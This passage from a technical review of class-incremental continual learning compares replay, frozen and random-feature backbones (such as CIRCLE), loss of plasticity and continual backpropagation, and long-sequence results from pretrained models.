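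The size of the dip can depend heavily on when replay happens. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) reports an average dip of 1.5 points with a replay schedule called rotation and about 16 points without it. When replay had to wait for a separate offline phase, the dip was 38 points. The full method reached 97.7 percent accuracy during the stream, so the problem was fairly easy.

A simple way to protect users from the drop is to keep the old network running until the new one has finished training. This requires memory for two networks and delays the new classes. It doesn't help a learner that has to use each update immediately, such as a robot learning as it works.

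### Isolating the effect of end-to-end training

These comparisons don't fully show whether training the backbone together with the head reduces the early drop, because the methods differ in other ways too. A fair experiment would start from copies of one network trained on the base classes. One copy would have a frozen backbone. In the others, training could change only the last layers, all layers with a penalty, or all layers without one.

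Everything else should be the same: the head, the new images, the stored exemplars or class statistics, the total memory, and the computation, including the search for good settings. The copy with the frozen backbone needs less computation, so it should be able to use the rest on its head. Researchers should also report its accuracy without that extra work, since saving computation is one of the main reasons for freezing.

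Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with first steps of different sizes and several class orders. Measuring $A_2$, $P_2$ and $J_2$ for every copy would show which part of the drop the extra freedom reduced. Frequent measurements during the step would show the temporary dip.

Dopico-Castro and colleagues used nearly this design with a pretrained network and found that adapting the network at every step gave only a small gain over adapting it at the first step alone.

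For networks trained from random weights, the closest evidence comes from Magistri and colleagues' search for the best penalty strengths in EFC++, which varied only how freely the backbone could change. With ten equal steps on CIFAR-100, accuracy was highest with a moderate penalty on drift in every direction. Weaker penalties led to more forgetting, and stronger ones made new classes harder to learn. With twenty steps, halving the penalty on important directions gave slightly better results after a cold start, while making the penalty on all directions ten times as strong did so after a warm start. This fits the idea that a backbone needs more freedom when its first step was small, but the differences were slight and the search didn't include a fully frozen backbone.

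## Why accuracy keeps declining over long sequences

After the early drop, accuracy usually keeps falling as new classes arrive. Part of this decline is expected because the model has more classes to choose from. The rest can come from forgetting, accumulated errors in estimating how the features of old classes have shifted, confusion between classes the model never saw together in training, or a decline in the network's ability to learn.

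### The gap to joint training

Let $G_t = J_t - A_t$ be the gap between joint training and the learner after step $t$, both measured on the classes seen so far. The learner's decline between two steps $s$ and $t$ splits into two parts:

$$A_s - A_t = \underbrace{(J_s - J_t)}_{\text{more classes}} + \underbrace{(G_t - G_s)}_{\text{wider gap}}$$

The numbers in this table are invented, in percent:

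| Classes seen | Joint training | Learner | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84 | 84 | 0 |
| 40 | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| 60 | 74 | 63 | 11 |
| 80 | 71 | 57 | 14 |
| 100 | 69 | 52 | 17 |

As the number of classes grows from 40 to 100, the incremental learner's accuracy falls by 18 points. Joint training falls by 9 points over the same range, so half of the decline comes from the larger number of classes. The other half is the growth in the gap between the incremental learner and joint training.

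Accuracy on old classes falls partly because the network has more classes to choose from, and the usual forgetting measure includes this part of the drop. Masana and colleagues therefore relied mainly on average accuracy in their survey.

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, proposed a measure that separates forgetting from the effect of having more classes to choose from. After step $t$, they test the network on the classes of the first $k$ steps and allow only those classes as answers. Forgetting is the network's best accuracy so far on this fixed problem minus its present accuracy. Suppose a network scores 84 percent on its first 20 classes and later, with 100 possible answers, only 60 percent. If it still scores 80 percent when only the original 20 classes are allowed as answers, forgetting accounts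 for 4 points of the 24-point drop, and the other 20 points have a different cause. However, the measure can't detect recency bias towards classes outside the fixed set, because it excludes them as answers.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that forgetting was not the main cause of the fall in accuracy in networks trained with replay. They trained a version of the network whose backbone learned only to separate classes within the same step, then fitted its head to all classes on balanced data. With ten steps on CIFAR-100 and 20 exemplars per class, this version ended at 34.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40.6 percent for ordinary replay. With the largest memory they tested, the scores were 56.6 and 66.8 percent. So a learner can lose about 10 points because its features don't separate classes from different steps, even when it has plenty of old images.

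### A learner whose features never move

CIRCLE, Jučas and Pan's method with fixed random features, can't forget through feature drift. This makes it a useful control. It relies on reservoirs, which are recurrent networks with fixed random weights. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running state. CIRCLE processes an image as follows:

1. A few random convolutional layers respond to simple local patterns.
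2. CIRCLE divides the result into patches, and reservoirs scan them from left to right, right to left, top to bottom and bottom to top.
3. It takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature over the image, and a random projection shortens the resulting list.
4. It does this with several sets of random weights, divides the sets into groups, and gives each group its own streaming discriminant head (SLDA). The prediction is the average of the heads' probabilities.

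Only the heads learn from images, and because they depend on running sums, the final accuracy is the same however the classes are divided into steps.

With ten steps on CIFAR-100, CIRCLE had an average incremental accuracy of 55.3 percent and a final accuracy of 45.3 percent. The first nine measurements must therefore have averaged about 56.4 percent, 11 points above the final result. Neither drift nor outdated statistics can explain this decline, so it must come from the classes themselves, which increase in number and may also become harder. Part of any learner's decline should then have the same cause. This is an inference from two summary figures that Jučas and Pan report for another purpose.

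The size of this effect depends on the features. ACIL also has a fixed backbone and an exact head, and Jiang and colleagues ran it on a pretrained vision transformer. Over ten steps on CIFAR-100, its accuracy averaged 91.2 percent and ended at 86.7, a difference of 4.5 points compared with 10 for CIRCLE. Adding classes lowers accuracy less when the features are better, so we can't simply subtract CIRCLE's decline from another network's.

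### From 10 steps to 100

Jučas and Pan compared CIRCLE with ten other methods, all from a cold start and without exemplars. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100 for some of them, in percent.

| Method | Backbone | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFC++ | Trained at every step | 52.7 | 42.1 | 27.0 | 16.4 |
| AdaGauss | Trained at every step | 46.6 | 40.8 | 15.6 | 6.9 |
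| LwF | Trained at every step | 28.9 | 18.1 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| DS-AL | Frozen after the first step | 41.8 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 15.0 |
| FeCAM | Frozen after the first step | 33.1 | 23.1 | 21.0 | 13.9 |
| CIRCLE | Random, never trained | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

EFC++ was 7 points ahead of CIRCLE with ten steps but 29 points behind with 100. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-Subset, EFC++ still led with 20 steps, but CIRCLE was ahead of every other method with 50.

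Magistri and colleagues, who developed EFC++, find that drift affects the earliest classes most and makes their stored prototypes progressively less reliable. But accumulated drift errors probably don't explain the whole fall of EFC++, because DS-AL fell almost as far and has no drift, since its backbone is frozen. With more steps, each step also has fewer classes. DS-AL's backbone trained on 10 classes in the first column and on a single class in the last, which is probably why it got so much worse.

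Small steps also hurt EFC++, because its backbone learns only to separate the classes within each step. It beat DS-AL, which freezes its backbone, by 11 points with ten steps but by only 1 point with 50 steps of two classes each. At that step size, continuing to train the backbone added almost nothing. To separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of their size, researchers would have to lengthen the sequence while keeping the step size fixed.

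The 100-step column has another problem, because with one class per step, the softmax over the current step's classes always gives that class a probability of 1. The cross-entropy loss is then $-\log 1 = 0$, and its gradient is also zero. After the first step, the backbones of EFC++ and AdaGauss kept changing only through their other loss terms, which don't train them to recognise classes. Jučas and Pan point this out and warn against attributing the result to drift error alone. Their 50-step results don't have this problem.

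They also used a single class order throughout, which could have affected the final accuracy of every method except CIRCLE.

CIRCLE's average incremental accuracy rose from 55.3 percent with ten steps to 55.9 with 20, 57.0 with 50 and 57.2 with 100, although the classifier was no better. With ten steps, the average includes measurements after 10, 20, 30 classes and so on. With 100 steps, it includes one after every class, starting with a single class, where any classifier scores 100 percent. The extra early measurements are easy and raise the average. This happens with every other method too, so a method's average can stay level as the steps get smaller even though its classifier is getting worse.

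The ratio of final to average accuracy roughly shows how quickly each method declines. With ten steps, final accuracy was 79 percent of the average for EFC++ and 82 percent for CIRCLE. With 100 steps, it was 61 percent for EFC++ and 79 percent for CIRCLE. Much of EFC++'s decline over ten steps could therefore come from having more classes to distinguish, but over 100 steps most of its decline clearly has another cause.

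Features that don't drift can still be poor. When Jučas and Pan replaced the reservoirs with other untrained networks, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to between 13.6 and 31.0 percent. When they kept the reservoirs but used a nearest-class-mean head, it was only 15.0 percent. Still, the 31.0 percent came from randomly initialised ResNet-18 networks, whose final accuracy doesn't depend on the number of steps either, and it is higher than EFC++ achieved with 50 steps after training the same type of network.

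CIRCLE's accuracy is also far below the 71.0 percent that joint training reached in Magistri and colleagues' experiments. Its practical advantage is training speed. With 20 steps on CIFAR-100, it trained in 2 minutes, compared with 98 minutes for EFC++. Its predictions may be slower, because each image must pass through every reservoir.

### ImageNet in 500 steps

Jučas and Pan then divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 steps of two. CIRCLE had the highest accuracy of the six methods they compared at every point of the sequence, and its accuracy on the first two classes never reached zero. Accuracy on those two classes fell to zero after about 30 steps with EFC++ and after about 75 with AdaGauss.

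Neither of the methods that trained their backbones finished the sequence. Jučas and Pan stopped EFC++ after almost five days, and numerical errors made AdaGauss fail after about 110 steps. The experiment therefore shows that these methods become impractical at this length, but it gives no final accuracy to compare with CIRCLE's. It used only two random seeds, and none of the methods started from a pretrained model.

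The backbone may still hold some information about the first two classes, despite zero accuracy on them. Jučas and Pan didn't retrain the head to check.

### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse than a fresh network at learning new data. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, isolated this effect on CIFAR-100 by keeping all the old data in the training set. They trained a ResNet-18 on 5 classes, then on 10, and so on up to 100, with 200 passes through the data at each step. After each step, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The difference in accuracy is again the gap to joint training, but forgetting can't contribute much to it because no data are missing.

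At first, the incrementally trained network was more accurate than one trained from scratch, so earlier training helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by 100 classes its accuracy was 5 percent lower. Many of its units had become almost inactive, and the remaining ones had become more alike.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training that also replaces a few little-used units. It keeps a running score $u$ for each unit, based on the unit's output $h$ and its outgoing weights $w_k$:

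$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

From time to time, it gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's predictions at first. It then protects the unit from replacement for 1,000 updates. In the 512-unit last layer, this replaced about one unit every 200 updates. The deficit disappeared, and the network ended at 76.1 percent accuracy on all 100 classes.

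A loss of about 5 percent is small compared with the gaps of learners that can't keep their data. In Jučas and Pan's comparison, EFC++ ended roughly 29 points below joint training after the same 20 steps of 5 classes. The two experiments used different networks and training, but loss of plasticity probably explains only a small part of the slow decline at this length. It could matter much more over longer sequences. Dohare and colleagues also trained networks on thousands of separate two-class problems. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on the early problems, but by the 2,000th they did little or no better than a linear classifier.

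### When old images are plentiful

A replay method may or may not show lost plasticity, depending on how many images it stores. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the same stored images on CIFAR-100, learned in ten steps. One continues training the existing network, and the other restarts from random weights at every step. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

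| Exemplars per class | Share of data stored | Continue training | Start again at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| 100 | 20% | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| 200 | 40% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 300 | 60% | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 80% | 75.7 | 78.9 |

When the learner stores few exemplars, its old weights are valuable because they retain knowledge from images it no longer has. Once it stores more than about half the data, the old weights hinder learning. Forgetting therefore matters more than lost plasticity in the usual benchmarks with 20 exemplars per class.

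Cho and colleagues also report that accuracy on new classes fell as memory grew, and take this as a sign of lost plasticity. Some of that fall may be more harmless, because a small memory produces recency bias, which inflates accuracy on the newest classes, and a larger memory removes that bias. The comparison with fresh networks is stronger evidence of lost plasticity.

Continual backpropagation didn't help in their experiments. It scored 47.2 percent with 20 exemplars per class and 70.5 percent with 200, slightly below plain replay in both cases. Their method partly resets the less useful weights to the values they had before the step, then averages the network's weights over the rest of training. It scored 52.0 and 73.6 percent. Resetting alone gave 48.7 and 70.8 percent, and averaging alone gave 50.2 and 72.3 percent, so averaging contributed more.

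Ten steps are too few to show how well replay works over a long sequence. When Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues increased the number of steps from 10 to 20, final accuracy fell from 40.6 to 34.2 percent with 20 exemplars per class but stayed at about 67 percent with the largest memory. The additional loss therefore came from the images missing from memory, not from the number of steps itself. Castro and colleagues found that, with 2,000 exemplars, average accuracy was about the same whether each step added 2 classes or 10. That suggests replay can work over about 50 steps, although the average for smaller steps includes more early measurements, which may hide some decline.

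### How general the loss of plasticity is

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that the usual tests exaggerate how much networks lose their ability to learn, because the tests switch tasks abruptly. They added intermediate stages to four such tests, including one that gives every image a new random label and one that shuffles the pixels. For example, they blended the old and new images or mixed samples from both tasks in changing proportions. Networks kept their ability to learn for longer when the change was gradual.

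None of the four tests adds classes to an existing set, so the result applies only indirectly to class-incremental learning. In Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the new classes made up half the data at the second step but only 5 percent at the last. The deficit kept growing even as the changes became more gradual, but the abrupt early steps may have done lasting damage.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) stored past data and processed it with a transformer. They report in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* that the loss of plasticity disappeared in regression, classification and a reinforcement-learning problem. Storage alone can't explain this, because Dohare and colleagues' network also had all its old data. Wang and colleagues suspect that the transformer learns from the stored examples in its input, without having to change its weights.

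*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that adding continual backpropagation to a reinforcement learning algorithm generally did not improve performance in simulated movement tasks. The paper concludes that the bottleneck in these tasks was keeping old knowledge. Together with Cho and colleagues' result, this suggests that replacing units helps mainly when there are few other problems.

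### Long sequences from a pretrained start

Pretrained models avoid the problem of a tiny first step, so their results over long sequences show the effect of the number of steps more clearly. Jiang and colleagues divided the 200 classes of ImageNet-R into 10, 20 and 50 steps, without exemplars. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

| Method | What it trains | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
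|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIL | Head only | 68.4 | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| RanPAC | Adapts on the first step, then head only | 77.6 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| CODA-Prompt | Prompts, every step | 73.0 | 64.7 | 45.4 |
| EASE | New adapters, every step | 76.2 | 74.6 | 68.7 |
| SLCA | Whole network, every step | 76.8 | 76.6 | 72.9 |
| MIN | New noise modules, every step | 79.8 | 78.1 | 75.7 |

ACIL's accuracy hardly changed, as expected with fixed features and an exact head. Yet most of the methods that declined still finished above it. SLCA lost about 4 points between 10 and 50 steps but still finished 5 points ahead of ACIL, because adapting to drawings and paintings had improved its features. On the bird species of CUB-200, however, the frozen method had finished well ahead. Stable accuracy is therefore a reason to freeze the features only if they are good enough to begin with. RanPAC's accuracy probably fell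 because its first step shrank from 20 classes to 4, which left less data for adaptation.

Jiang and colleagues' method, MIN, keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds small modules that disturb the features. At each step, MIN trains a new module to suppress patterns that would cause the model to confuse classes, then mixes all the modules using learned weights.

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE*, extended the comparison to 100 steps, with 10 of 1,000 classes in each. Their method uses one adapter for the whole sequence but lets each step change only a few of its weights:

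1. It trains briefly on the new classes with a penalty on every change, and notes which of the unused weights change most anyway.
2. It selects the top 5 percent of the unused weights and undoes the brief training.
3. It trains only the selected weights, then freezes them for good.

After 100 steps, CLARE's accuracy was 66.9 percent. APER, which adapts only on the first step, reached 62.2 percent and EASE 53.5. SD-LoRA and InfLoRA, which, like CLARE, merge all their updates into one model, fell to 28.2 and 27.0 percent. With ten steps on ImageNet-R, SD-LoRA had been less than 3 points behind CLARE, so short benchmarks did not reveal this failure. SD-LoRA's result also varied widely across three random seeds, averaging 13.3 percent with a standard deviation of 12.8.

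CLARE avoids interference by freezing part of its adapter at every step, which leaves less capacity for later steps. The first step can use 5 percent of the adapter, but the hundredth can use only about 0.03 percent, and by then 99.4 percent is frozen. The shrinking capacity didn't seem to hurt accuracy over 50 steps, where an adapter a quarter of the size was only 0.1 points worse. A schedule that gave every step the same share of the whole adapter ended at 53.2 percent accuracy after 100 steps, because later steps had to overwrite weights that earlier ones relied on. But CLARE's free weights are limited, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps would need a larger adapter or a new one.

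The 100-step comparison doesn't include a frozen backbone with a closed-form head such as ACIL's. APER came second with a much simpler head, which suggests that such a method would have been a serious competitor.
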